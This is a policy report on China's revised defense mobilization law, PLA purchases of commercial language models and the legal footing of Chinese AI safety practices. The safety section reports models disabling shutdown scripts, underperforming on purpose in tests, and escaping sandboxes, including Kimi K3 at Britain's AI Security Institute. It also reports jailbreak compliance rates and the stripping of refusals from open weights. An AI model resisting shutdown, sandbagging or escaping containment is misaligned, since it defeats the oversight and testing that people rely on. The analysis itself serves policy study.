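The March issue also reprints an article from PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, in which Liang Min and Yang Shengli argue that officials can no longer rely on registers, which work for trucks but not for data, algorithms and radio spectrum, because these change too fast. Liang and Yang want a "digital twin", a live computer model of everything the state could mobilize in new fields. It would track satellites, networks, specialists and stocks of advanced chips, with real-time data links to key companies.

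Algorithms would then match needs to resources. If an attack cut a communications link, for example, the system would find another route, identify the right team of experts and draft a response. People would still make the key decisions and the difficult ethical ones. But Liang and Yang also want the system to keep working by itself when commanders are out of contact, when nobody could check its decisions. They suggest testing it through frequent exercises and reporting any flaws in the algorithms to the developers, but they do not discuss the harm a wrong match could cause.

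Liang and Yang also call for new rules on requisitioning intangible assets, which suggests that the law in force at the time did not clearly cover algorithms and data. But Thorne found other Chinese academics who argued that the state could already requisition intangible property, and even goods that had not yet been made.

Hoffman reads two more PLA Daily articles as a guide to the purpose of the law's technology provisions. The first, from March 2025, describes a scenario in which large models automatically convert mobilization potential into usable capability and goods move "from factories directly to battlefields". The second, from March 2026, states that civilian technology, infrastructure and resources "can be directly integrated into the combat system".

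These sources are good evidence of what some military writers hope for, but much weaker evidence of what exists. Nearly everything in Liang and Yang's article is something the state "can" or "should" build. The editor asserts in a closing note that practice has already proved AI's value for mobilization, but gives no example.

These writers also treat AI mainly as a tool for running mobilization, and much less as something to mobilize. Liang and Yang mention chips only as one of the stocks to track, and they do not explain how the army would take over a developer's computing power or divide it among users. A civilian nationwide computing network, which China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes as a cornerstone of future infrastructure, may provide part of the means to do so. If the network lets officials see and schedule capacity in many data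 centres at once, a wartime planner could use it to do the same.

### Militia units inside technology firms

The militia is a part-time force whose members keep their civilian jobs. Since the late 1990s the army has tried to recruit fewer farmers to it and more people with technical skills, who serve in what the army calls "new-type" or "new-quality" units. Some of these units are inside companies. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity firm, has at least one unit in a Beijing suburb that protects local networks, trains specialists and researches offensive and defensive cyber operations. Deepinfar, a maker of underwater robots in Tianjin, has a unit for detection and rescue at sea.

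The 2021 draft index lists 22 kinds of cyber militia unit, whose tasks include network attack and steering public opinion. Its intelligence units include ones for "big data" and "smart voice". Thorne considers the list aspirational, so a listed unit may not exist in any city. In 2026, Liang and Yang still wanted the state to "pilot" reserve units in the AI industry, which suggests that few or none existed.

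Nobody outside the government knows how many technology firms have militia units. Chinese media reported in 2016 that more than 1,000 private companies had organized them, but the report did not make clear whether the figure covered the whole country or only the city of Ningbo.

Many firms take part reluctantly because training disrupts work. Since 2021, observers in China have noticed technology companies filling their militia units with sales staff and members of the company's party organization instead of engineers, which meets the quota but leaves the army with cyber units that can't conduct cyber operations. Local governments have responded by making the training less disruptive, and one Shenzhen district offers housing and financial help to private firms that form units. Recorded Future's *China's Militia Forces Train to "Get Strong" in the New Era* judges that militia training is probably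 improving, though slowly and unevenly.

The state can also find engineers through rules in force since 1 January 2026, which the Shanghai newsletter printed in full. Reserve units can submit the names of technical specialists they want on the reserve register, and county conscription offices register those who meet the conditions. A unit could in principle ask for a particular Moonshot engineer by name, which would be harder for a company to avoid than a quota. However, registration is not a call-up, and the rules do not mention AI.

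A militia unit at an AI developer could matter for safety even if it never deployed. The staff who are best at getting a model to find software flaws often also test whether that ability is dangerous. If the army called them up for cyber operations, the developer would lose part of its testing team just as other officials were pressing it for faster releases.

### What the army already buys

The army can buy Chinese AI without waiting for mobilization. Georgetown's CSET examined thousands of requests for proposals that the army published in 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* found evidence that the army was using Chinese language models trained on American chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on three years of procurement documents and names DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek among the developers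 whose models military units wanted to deploy.

The requests include unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defense, ship tracking, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarizes work by three CSET researchers.

Counts for DeepSeek alone are smaller and less certain. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents in six months of 2025 that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, found a dozen military tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek, but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. DeepSeek and the defense ministry did not answer Reuters' questions, according to a reprint in the Taipei Times (2025).

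The same pattern appears in separate collections of documents, so it is safe to conclude that parts of the Chinese military want commercial language models and have sought them. A request for proposals shows what a unit wanted, but not whether it received a working product, and the most sensitive purchases probably never appear on a public website.

The documents contain much less information about the developers. Jamestown found that defense companies had won the contracts to build these tools. These contractors can work from DeepSeek's published weights without the company's help or knowledge. Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the army and defense industry had also adapted foreign models for intelligence work, which does not imply that the foreign companies cooperated. These tenders therefore do little to support the American allegation that DeepSeek willingly assisted the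 military.

The army's ordinary purchasing also extends well beyond the state sector. A separate Georgetown study of 338 organizations that had won AI-related military contracts found that close to three quarters were newer suppliers with no reported state ownership. Because these suppliers competed for paid work, a mobilization order would add little here. It would matter for what the army could not buy quickly enough in a war, such as a large share of a developer's chips.

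Safety checks can disappear in this market even if no one orders their removal. A contractor that adapts an open-weight model becomes responsible for how the new version behaves, and the original developer's tests no longer apply to it. The army may run its own tests, but it has no reason to publish the results.

### One plan for growth and defense

The policy behind these preparations is called "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities". Planners are meant to treat economic development and defense as one project, so that a port, satellite or AI model serves both from the start. In October 2025, the party adopted recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan that call for strengthening these capabilities and speeding up work in emerging fields.

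Preparation for mobilization has gone furthest in transport. The state keeps a catalogue of construction projects that must meet military requirements, and a 2017 law made those requirements easier to enforce. Qingdao's port, for example, built a terminal that can handle both naval vessels and large civilian ferries. The 2016 catalogue also lists data centres, but Thorne's examples of finished work are all ports, railways and airports.

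Hoffman concludes that a Chinese company working on critical technology should expect permanent pressure to make it useful to the military. That is a fair reading of the policy, but the policy does not settle whether commercial or military work takes priority when the two conflict. If Moonshot's engineers spent next month on a targeting tool for the army, for example, they could not spend it on a coding model for paying customers, even if both counted as part of one national project.

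### Could the system deliver?

The USCC chapter *China's New Measures for Control Mobilization and Resilience* (2024) finds that China's armed forces have become better at drawing on the civilian economy. Thorne, who testified before the USCC, a US congressional commission, thinks Chinese leaders have moderate and growing confidence in the system. Richter and Wang are more reserved, writing that actual improvements "remain to be seen".

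Domino Theory puts China's share of the world's drone production capacity at roughly 70 percent, but reports that researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated the country's drone industry could meet only about 60 percent of wartime needs. The think tank Dong Fang Hong attributed most of the shortfall to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms.

English readers have the 60 percent figure only second-hand, without the assumptions behind it. It could describe a short blockade or a war of several years, and it would depend heavily on how many drones the army expected to lose each week. The figure is evidence that Chinese specialists see a serious gap, but it is weaker evidence of how large the gap is.

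Optimists and pessimists both have reasons to slant their accounts. Richter and Wang point out that Beijing might advertise the system as ready, whatever its true state, to deter the United States. But people who work on mobilization get more money and attention by finding problems. An article reprinted in the January issue of the Shanghai newsletter complains that some leading officials treat mobilization as a "soft" target and pay it little attention. Its writers were arguing for more education in mobilization law, which gave them a reason to stress the problem, but they were also admitting a weakness to the officials responsible for it.

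Mobilizing an AI developer would differ from mobilizing a drone factory. A finished model can be copied to thousands of machines in hours, with no production line to convert. The chips needed to run it, however, are already scarce. A better survey would help officials find chips sooner, but they would have to take any chips for the army from existing users.

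## The safety practices of Chinese AI developers and their legal footing, 2023 to 2026

Chinese law requires AI developers to check what their chatbots tell the public, but not to test whether a model could escape a test environment or help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Developers that run such tests do so because an official framework recommends them, because they signed a pledge, or because they want to know the results. In a crisis, an official would need legal authority to set aside a binding rule, but a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time.

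### Testing before a public launch

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. One of the six was the National Development and Reform Commission, which now also runs the civilian side of mobilization. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes what the measures require. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Article 4 requires services to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect individual rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable.

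GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard published in April 2025, turns these aims into tests for 31 categories of risk. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the standard, building on its own document from February 2024. In that document, eight of the 31 categories cover violations of core socialist values, such as subversion and damage to the country's image. The 2024 document also required developers to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it was supposed to answer. The second limit prevented a chatbot from passing by refusing to discuss China at all.

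The standard is formally only "recommended", but developers must pass the assessment before launching a public chatbot, and a developer that ignored the standard would risk failing.

Under the 2024 document, developers were to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for misuse in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test for any of these risks. The questions a model must refuse could well include one about making nerve gas, but a refusal test shows only whether the model declines to answer. A dangerous-capability test measures what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals, which makes it more useful for a model like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

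### Labels, incidents and the Cybersecurity Law

Since September 2025, separate rules have required AI services to label what they generate, with a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users can ask for a file without the visible mark if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the request. The labels help people recognize fakes but are unrelated to how capable a model is.

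The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to prepare for security incidents and report them. A hack of DeepSeek's network would count as an incident, but a discovery by DeepSeek's testers that an unreleased model had lied to them probably would not, because no network had been harmed.

In October 2025 the Standing Committee added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2026), describes a 14-article amendment, in force since 1 January 2026, which also raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad. The new Article 20, the law's first mention of AI, imposes almost no duties on developers, so a company could hardly break it. It begins "The state shall support fundamental research in artificial intelligence", in the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, and commits the state to supporting algorithms and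 other key technologies. It also mentions ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision as tasks for the state. Regulators could cite the article when they write stricter rules.

### Uses outside the rules

The 2023 measures cover services offered "to the public" in mainland China. Article 2, available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The draft was broader, applying to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, but the final version dropped "develops", according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

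Moonshot can therefore train a new model, let its own engineers work with it for months and use it to help build the next one without registering it. The measures also do not cover services that only foreigners can use. It is less clear whether the measures cover published weights, because they regulate services and a downloadable file is arguably not one. But developers usually offer a chatbot or an API along with the weights, and Article 22 counts an API as a service.

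The 2023 measures don't mention the armed forces, but they don't cover an army unit running a model on its own servers, because the unit is not serving the public. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, whose testing requirements for language models, if it has any, are not public. A contractor that strips the refusals from DeepSeek's published weights for a theater command does not break the 2023 measures, and neither does a developer that builds a model without refusals for the Ministry of State Security. A wartime order to do such work would therefore not have to override any registration requirement.

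### The official frameworks

Chinese officials take dangerous capabilities and loss of control seriously, but they have addressed them mostly through guidance. TC260 issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, with the Cyberspace Administration's backing, and has updated it every September since.

According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the committee said in 2024 that it could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in a commentary quoted by China Daily.

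TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately performed worse once they recognized a test. It also describes models that broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction go beyond what they can predict and control.

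The framework also calls innovation and development the "first priority". Its safety guidance is for a whole industry that the government wants to grow, and it contains no instruction for developers to stop at a certain level of danger and wait for permission. China's best-known developers release open models. The framework acknowledges that others can remove these models' safety mechanisms and that developers can't send a fix to every copy.

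Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state television programme News 1+1 (2026) that the framework is guidance rather than mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they deal with a company. A developer that ignored it might face delays in its next registration. How much pressure this puts on developers depends on what the regulator wants at the time.

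In September 2025, TC260 adopted a more practical document, a guide to emergencies in generative AI services. It applies to service providers and the departments that handle incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide sorts incidents into ten types, such as data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks them by the importance of the service and the size of the losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It has four levels of severity and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

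In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies published guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These provisions are worded more like orders, but a requirement to "improve" is hard to enforce. Chinese standards also allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments.

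### Pledges and red lines

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed safety commitments organized by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and use red teams, people who attack a model to find its faults. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess misuse in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues suggest may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one.

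The commitments, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, do not say how bad a test result must be for a company to withhold a model. A company could run every promised test, get bad results and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. When a model gets near a "yellow line", its developer should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a "red line" can mean restricting further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. Developers would test for this with question sets on laboratory work and dangerous biological knowledge. The framework has comparable thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control.

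The policy is a model for others to copy, and no regulator has made it compulsory. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and to make each leading developer keep a similar policy. They argue that these requirements would suit China's emergency system, which already begins with prevention and monitoring. The requirements would also give safety teams a rule to cite when a manager or ministry wanted an earlier release.

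Companies' own safety practices are the hardest to observe. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-copying and hacking ability but did not publish the results. It did publish a safety report with the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. In that report, the company rated the model as moderately safe on its own and much safer with its "risk control system", which screens conversations on DeepSeek's own service but is not included with the downloadable weights.

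Publicity for newer models is mostly about ability. Zhou Li (2026), in an essay on AI and world order published by a Beijing reading club, introduces Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 by their size, rankings and price, and notes that all three companies released the full weights. Zhou reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhou presents this as a national success, though a safety team would read the score as a measure of how much the model could help an attacker.

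### What outside testers found

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade companies from public documents and a questionnaire. In July 2025, DeepSeek and Z.AI, then called Zhipu, each got an F. In December the panel gave each a D and Alibaba a D-minus, while the best American companies got a C-plus. The grades measure disclosure and governance as much as the models, and the institute acknowledged that some of the practices it grades, such as having a whistleblowing policy, are less common in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that Chinese companies rely less on self-regulation because the state already regulates them, though the state's rules focus on other dangers.

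In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. The center belongs to a department that also restricts chip sales to China, so it isn't disinterested, but bias in choosing the questions would not easily explain such a large gap. The center tested downloaded weights without the screening on DeepSeek's own service. The result is therefore a fair measure of what a contractor or criminal could get from the downloaded model, but it probably overstates what ordinary users of DeepSeek's service in China would see.

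Chinese testers have also looked for dangerous abilities. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against its thresholds and found that none crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. That November, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often untrained people could get complete attack code.

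All of these results are for models at least a year old. More recently, in August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the sandbox, or sealed test environment, in which Britain's AI Security Institute was examining it. American models had already done similar things. K3's weights were public by then, so its developer, Moonshot, could not have withdrawn the model. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that American and Chinese companies should have direct channels for sharing safety information.

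### A promised AI law

China still has no general AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025. In March 2026, however, the justice minister, He Rong, spoke of faster research on AI legislation, and in July the planning agency promised to speed up an "Artificial Intelligence Law", according to the technology site IT Home (2026).

Caixin (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the planning agency, promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, further laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Wang gave no draft or date.

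"Life cycle" could be the important part, because rules that applied during training would cover internal work that the 2023 measures do not. But GB/T 45654 already covers every stage from collecting training data to monitoring a finished service, and it still mainly tests content. Whether the new standards include dangerous capabilities matters more than how many stages they cover. The law's treatment of military and security users also matters more, and Wang said nothing about it.

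Two weeks later, Qing Yuan (2026) published an unusually blunt warning in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. Qing Yuan states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also worries that military AI, by shortening decision times in command systems, makes it easier for an algorithm's mistake to escalate a conflict.

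*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The warning is a single sentence in a long essay on global governance, which also covers the gap between rich and poor countries and criticizes unilateral export controls. The essay proposes laws, monitoring, warning systems and emergency response. It calls for "reasonable" room for industry to experiment and does not call for a slowdown.

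Before the essay appeared, Xi Jinping had told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control". That month Zhong Yan (2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, described how two OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Zhong called on leading companies to add guardrails but treated the incident as proof that America gives too little attention to safety, an argument that became harder to make after K3 escaped the next month.

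Some Chinese developers seem less worried than the Party writers in *Qiushi*. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Party writers can make an accident more politically damaging for such companies but have no power to make them run tests.

### Planning for an AI disaster

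The government has also begun to include AI in its disaster planning. The National Emergency Response Plan, issued jointly by the party's Central Committee and the State Council in February 2025, directs officials to monitor "artificial intelligence security" along with risks such as earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual movements in financial markets. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that China classifies AI incidents alongside natural disasters.

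That reads a little too much into the list, which covers what officials should watch for early signs of trouble. A different passage of the plan defines emergencies, grouping them under natural disasters, accidents, public health and public security. It does not mention AI, but it counts cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents. Those would easily include a model breaking into a hospital network. If a model helped someone create a disease, the plan would presumably treat the result as an epidemic or a terrorist attack, by which time testing could no longer help.

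Under the plan, the Cyberspace Administration would coordinate the response to a cybersecurity emergency. When an accident is foreseeable, authorities can order businesses to stop operating if the law allows it, which might mean switching off a dangerous model. During an emergency, they can also requisition or expropriate property as emergency supplies. The state therefore already has civilian powers to shut down or take a developer's servers without a mobilization order, though it is not known to have used them on an AI company.

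### Who could waive each practice

The measures on generative AI and labelling are agency rules, which rank well below statutes. The agencies that wrote them can amend them, and the constitution lets the State Council change or annul them. A duty in the Cybersecurity Law is harder to remove, because only the legislature can change a statute. But the legislature can act quickly when the leadership wants it to, as when its Standing Committee suspended parts of the old mobilization law in 2021. The table shows who could lawfully end each practice in ordinary times.

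| Practice | Legal basis | Who could lawfully waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and registration of public chatbots | 2023 measures, Article 17 | The issuing agencies or the State Council; not required for internal, military or foreign-only use |
| Training a public model to refuse banned content | 2023 measures, Article 4; tests in GB/T 45654 | The issuing agencies or the State Council |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 2025 labelling rules | The issuing agencies or the State Council; a user can ask to leave off the visible label |
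| Reporting cybersecurity incidents | Cybersecurity Law | The Standing Committee |
| Reporting dangerous behavior found in internal tests | No clear duty | The company |
| Monitoring a model in use for dangerous requests | Binding for illegal content on public services; otherwise guidance | The issuing agencies for the binding part; the company for the rest |
| Human control over AI agents | May 2026 guidelines | The issuing agencies; companies have much room to interpret them |
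| Tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control | TC260 framework, industry pledges, company policy | The company |
| Outside safety assessment | Optional under Chinese standards | The company |
| Holding back a model that crosses a red line | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, where a company adopts it | The company |
| Keeping model weights private for safety reasons | No safety rule requires it | The company |

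## The revised mobilization law of August 2026

The mobilization law in force since 1 October 2026 gives the state new claims on data, software and technology, but most of these apply to businesses that work for the armed forces or supply those that do. Much of the rest repeats the 2010 law. The law contains no rule on how developers test AI models or when they may release them.

### Late additions to the draft

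The state planning agency and the Central Military Commission's mobilization department wrote the first version, according to the official explanation hosted by NPC Observer (2026). The Ministry of Justice then revised it with both bodies and the military's legal bureau. The explanation presents the revision mainly as a reorganization. It would write the reform begun in 2019 into law, settle who drafts which plans, and bring the law into line with newer rules on reservists. The explanation does not mention AI, data or software.

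The legislature gave the 80-article draft a first reading on 27 April 2026, took up a second version on 25 August and passed the law three days later. Several of the provisions that matter most to AI companies date from this last stage. Huang Haihua, a spokesman for the legislature's legal affairs commission, listed some of them in a briefing that People's Daily reported: a definition of mobilization, an article on emerging fields, a duty to answer the survey of mobilization potential and a limit on special measures. Xinhua also reported clearer rules on data and a ban on false information about mobilization.

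Neither summary mentioned expropriation. The April draft, also on NPC Observer, had a chapter on the "requisition" of civilian resources. Xinhua reports that the chapter is titled "expropriation, requisition and compensation" in the final law. The April text that Hoffman analysed contained neither the expropriation power nor the article on emerging fields.

The table compares the 2010 law with the revision. "Draft" marks wording from the April text.

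| Subject | 2010 law | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of mobilization | Undefined | Turning economic and social strength into defense strength (Article 2) |
| Data | No provision | State collects and uses data "closely related" to mobilization (7) |
| Emerging fields | No provision | State develops mobilization forces in them (8) |
| Peacetime preparation | Duty on citizens and organizations (5) | Same duty (10) |
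| Secrecy | No general duty | Covers state, work and trade secrets and personal information (11) |
| Grounds | Sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security (8) | Adds development interests (13) |
| Emergency route | Act first, report at the same time (9) | Same route, with the added ground (14) |
| Potential survey | Officials count resources (19) | Companies must also supply accurate data (26) |
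| Military suppliers' reserves | Equipment, materials, technology (39) | Adds data and software (47) |
| Priority supply to military producers | Energy, materials, equipment, parts | Adds technology, data and software (49) |
| Organizations that owe national defense service | Telecoms, media, energy and others (51) | Adds cybersecurity (draft, 58) |
| Civilian property | Requisition (54–58) | Requisition and expropriation |
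| Special measures | Limits on area and duration (65) | Must also be necessary and reasonable |
| Legal proceedings that may stop | Lawsuits, administrative reviews, arbitration (67) | Adds state compensation claims and supervisory investigations (draft, 75) |
| Refusing survey data | No listed penalty | Order to comply, then compulsion and a possible fine (draft, 77) |

### Did the threshold fall?

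Article 2 of the revised law defines mobilization by its purpose, which is for the state to take "necessary" measures against a threat, ensure a fast switch from peace to war, and turn economic and social strength into defense strength (People's Daily notice of the law's entry into force, *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). The definition does not require an attack or a declared war.

The only new ground for mobilization in the revised law is "development interests," which was already in the National Defense Law. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine counts unity and security among the new grounds, but both were in Article 8 of the 2010 law, as the Chaozhou city government's copy shows.

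The emergency route also comes from the 2010 law. Article 14 keeps it, still without a deadline for a vote or a rule for what happens if the legislators object.

The revised law also lowers the threshold for the emergency route, which lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission act ahead of the legislature, by extending it to threats to development interests. Article 47 of the National Defense Law, in China Daily's translation, names development interests as a reason for general or local mobilization but does not mention acting ahead of the legislature. Suppose a foreign government switched off the overseas data centres that Chinese AI companies rent. Under the old mobilization law, the two bodies would have had to call that a direct threat to China's security before using the emergency route. Now they could call it a direct threat to China's development interests, though they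 would still have to show, at least on paper, that it required an immediate response.

The added ground could also make mobilization last longer, since foreign controls on advanced chips have already lasted for years, whereas a naval clash might end in a week. Article 19 provides for lifting the measures once the threat has gone, by the same procedure that imposed them, but it sets no maximum period and requires no renewal.

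The revision removes the 2010 law's clause giving the State Council and the Central Military Commission joint leadership of mobilization. The two bodies still propose and organize mobilization, but Article 17 puts a national mobilization commission in charge of coordination, under the "centralized and unified leadership" of the party's Central Committee. Local commissions work under the party committee at their own level. If the planning agency and the army wanted the same chips, the law now points to a forum for settling the dispute, though it still does not specify who should get them.

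### Data and emerging fields

Article 7 provides for a data service system suited to mobilization. Under it, the state collects and uses "closely related" data in accordance with the law and keeps it secure. The April draft included the data service system but not the language on collecting, using and securing data. The law does not define "closely related", name the agency that collects the data or limit collection to wartime.

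The article does not directly require a company to hand anything over. Because collection must follow "the law", officials would need a power from another provision. The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate with the police and state security, but a local mobilization office is neither. The office could use the potential survey, but that is a count of resources, so it would more naturally cover the size of a developer's data centre than its users' conversations.

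Under Article 8, which is a single sentence, the state promotes the use of advanced technology in mobilization and "develops mobilization forces in emerging fields". The article does not mention artificial intelligence, though many reports say the law covers it. The omission was a choice of wording, since the same legislature had written AI into the Cybersecurity Law ten months earlier.

Chinese experts interpret Article 8 as covering AI. Tong Xinyu (2026), a PLA Daily reporter, interviewed two of them for the military press in October. Xu Kui, a professor at the army's National Defense University, listed the emerging fields as mainly the oceans, space, cyberspace, biology and artificial intelligence. Officials will probably use the term the same way, because Xu's list matches the party's talk of "new-domain" forces. But only the Standing Committee can give a binding interpretation.

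Even if AI clearly counts as an emerging field, the article places its duty on the state. It would support a budget for a militia unit of AI engineers, or for software that matches army requests to civilian stocks. It does not give officials the power to demand that Moonshot retrain a model. Xu called the article a general legal basis for the next step of building up these forces, so more specific rules may follow.

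Li Weihai, who heads the national security school at China University of Political Science and Law, went further in Tong's interview. Li said the new provisions extend mobilization from people, materials and money to data support, computing-power scheduling and network protection. Neither Article 7 nor Article 8 mentions computing power. Li may have been describing what the drafters intended, and a wartime planner would obviously want to schedule computing power, but the text does not include that power. To obtain computing power, the state would have to take it as equipment, contract for it or use special measures.

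### What companies owe in peacetime

Article 10 requires organizations and citizens to complete mobilization preparations in peacetime "in accordance with the law", and to carry out their assigned tasks after activation. Article 5 of the 2010 law was almost identical. The phrase "in accordance with the law" ties the duty to preparations required elsewhere, so Article 10 alone does not oblige a company such as DeepSeek to, for example, keep a tenth of its chips idle for the army.

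Article 26 makes the potential survey part of the government's regular statistics and provides for continual updating. Anyone the survey covers must supply the required information truthfully, accurately, completely and on time. The April draft would have punished companies for withholding survey data but had no clause clearly requiring them to provide it, so the final version added one.

After activation, a mobilization office can also collect information directly if the usual channels cannot easily supply it and the mobilization commission at its level approves. An office in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, could then send its own staff to ask how many chips the company was using and for what, without waiting for the statistics bureau. It could also learn where the model weights were stored, but Article 26 covers only information about resources, so it would not entitle the office to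 the weights or the chips.

Local officials will have more reason to ask companies about their computing capacity, because Articles 5 and 6 set performance targets for mobilization work and create a system for testing whether the capability exists. Li described this to Tong as a "rigid constraint" on preparations. Officials who once treated the survey as a formality may now face a superior who checks the results. They may also be tempted to report computing capacity that nobody could free up, since a higher figure would help them meet the targets.

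Under Articles 21 to 25, the national commission drafts an overall plan for carrying out mobilization, its member agencies write plans for their own sectors, and provinces write theirs. The armed forces state what they need, and military bodies then build the mobilization plans into their combat readiness plans. A developer could appear in several of these documents. The law does not require officials to show a company the parts that concern it, though they would have to tell it something if they wanted it to prepare.

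Article 11 requires everyone involved in mobilization work to protect the secrets they learn through it, including trade secrets and "work secrets", which are internal official matters below the level of state secrets. Xu described the duty as new. It helps a developer when an official learns about its chip inventory or unreleased model, because the official may not illegally disclose that information. The duty also binds the developer, so an engineer who learned that the army planned to use a model might have to keep the plan from outside safety researchers, even if it was not a state secret.

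Articles 27 to 29 also set peacetime rules for construction projects and "important products" closely related to defense. Those listed in an official catalogue must meet defense requirements. The planning agency and military departments draw up the catalogue with other ministries, and the State Council and the Central Military Commission approve it. Officials must seek the military's views while a listed product is being designed.

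These articles largely carry over from 2010 and apply only to items in the catalogue, which has included data centres since 2016. The law itself does not list any AI model. If a model were added to the catalogue, Article 29 would favour advanced civilian standards where they met defense needs and military standards otherwise. A civilian safety standard could therefore still apply to a military product, but only if the military found it suitable.

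### Military suppliers and the companies that serve them

Articles 47 and 49 contain the law's clearest references to software. Article 47 covers organizations with tasks in military research, production, conversion to military production, or maintenance. They must hold reserves of the equipment, materials, technology, data and software that their tasks require, keep skilled teams, prepare plans and hold regular drills. The 2010 version covered production and maintenance but left out research, data, software and drills.

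This duty applies only to technology companies with a military task. If Z.AI had a task to maintain a language model for a naval headquarters, it would have to keep the software, data and staff it needed for that work. MiniMax, with no such task, would have no duty under the article, even if its model were better. The law does not specify how a company acquires a task or whether it can decline one. Article 48 gives the market a role and encourages companies to take part, so the state will presumably try contracts and subsidies first.

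Article 49 applies only after activation, and it covers companies further down the supply chain. Military producers must deliver on time and to the required quality. Companies that supply them with energy, equipment, materials, parts, technology, data or software must put the producers' needs first. The revision again added technology, data and software to the list.

A cloud company could come under this rule without a contract with the army. If a missile manufacturer ran its design software in an Alibaba data centre, Alibaba would have to give that work priority over work for a bank or a film studio. The same would apply to a developer that sold the manufacturer access to its model. It is less clear whether a developer "provides" software when a contractor downloads published weights. Even if it does, the contractor may need nothing more from the developer once it has the weights.

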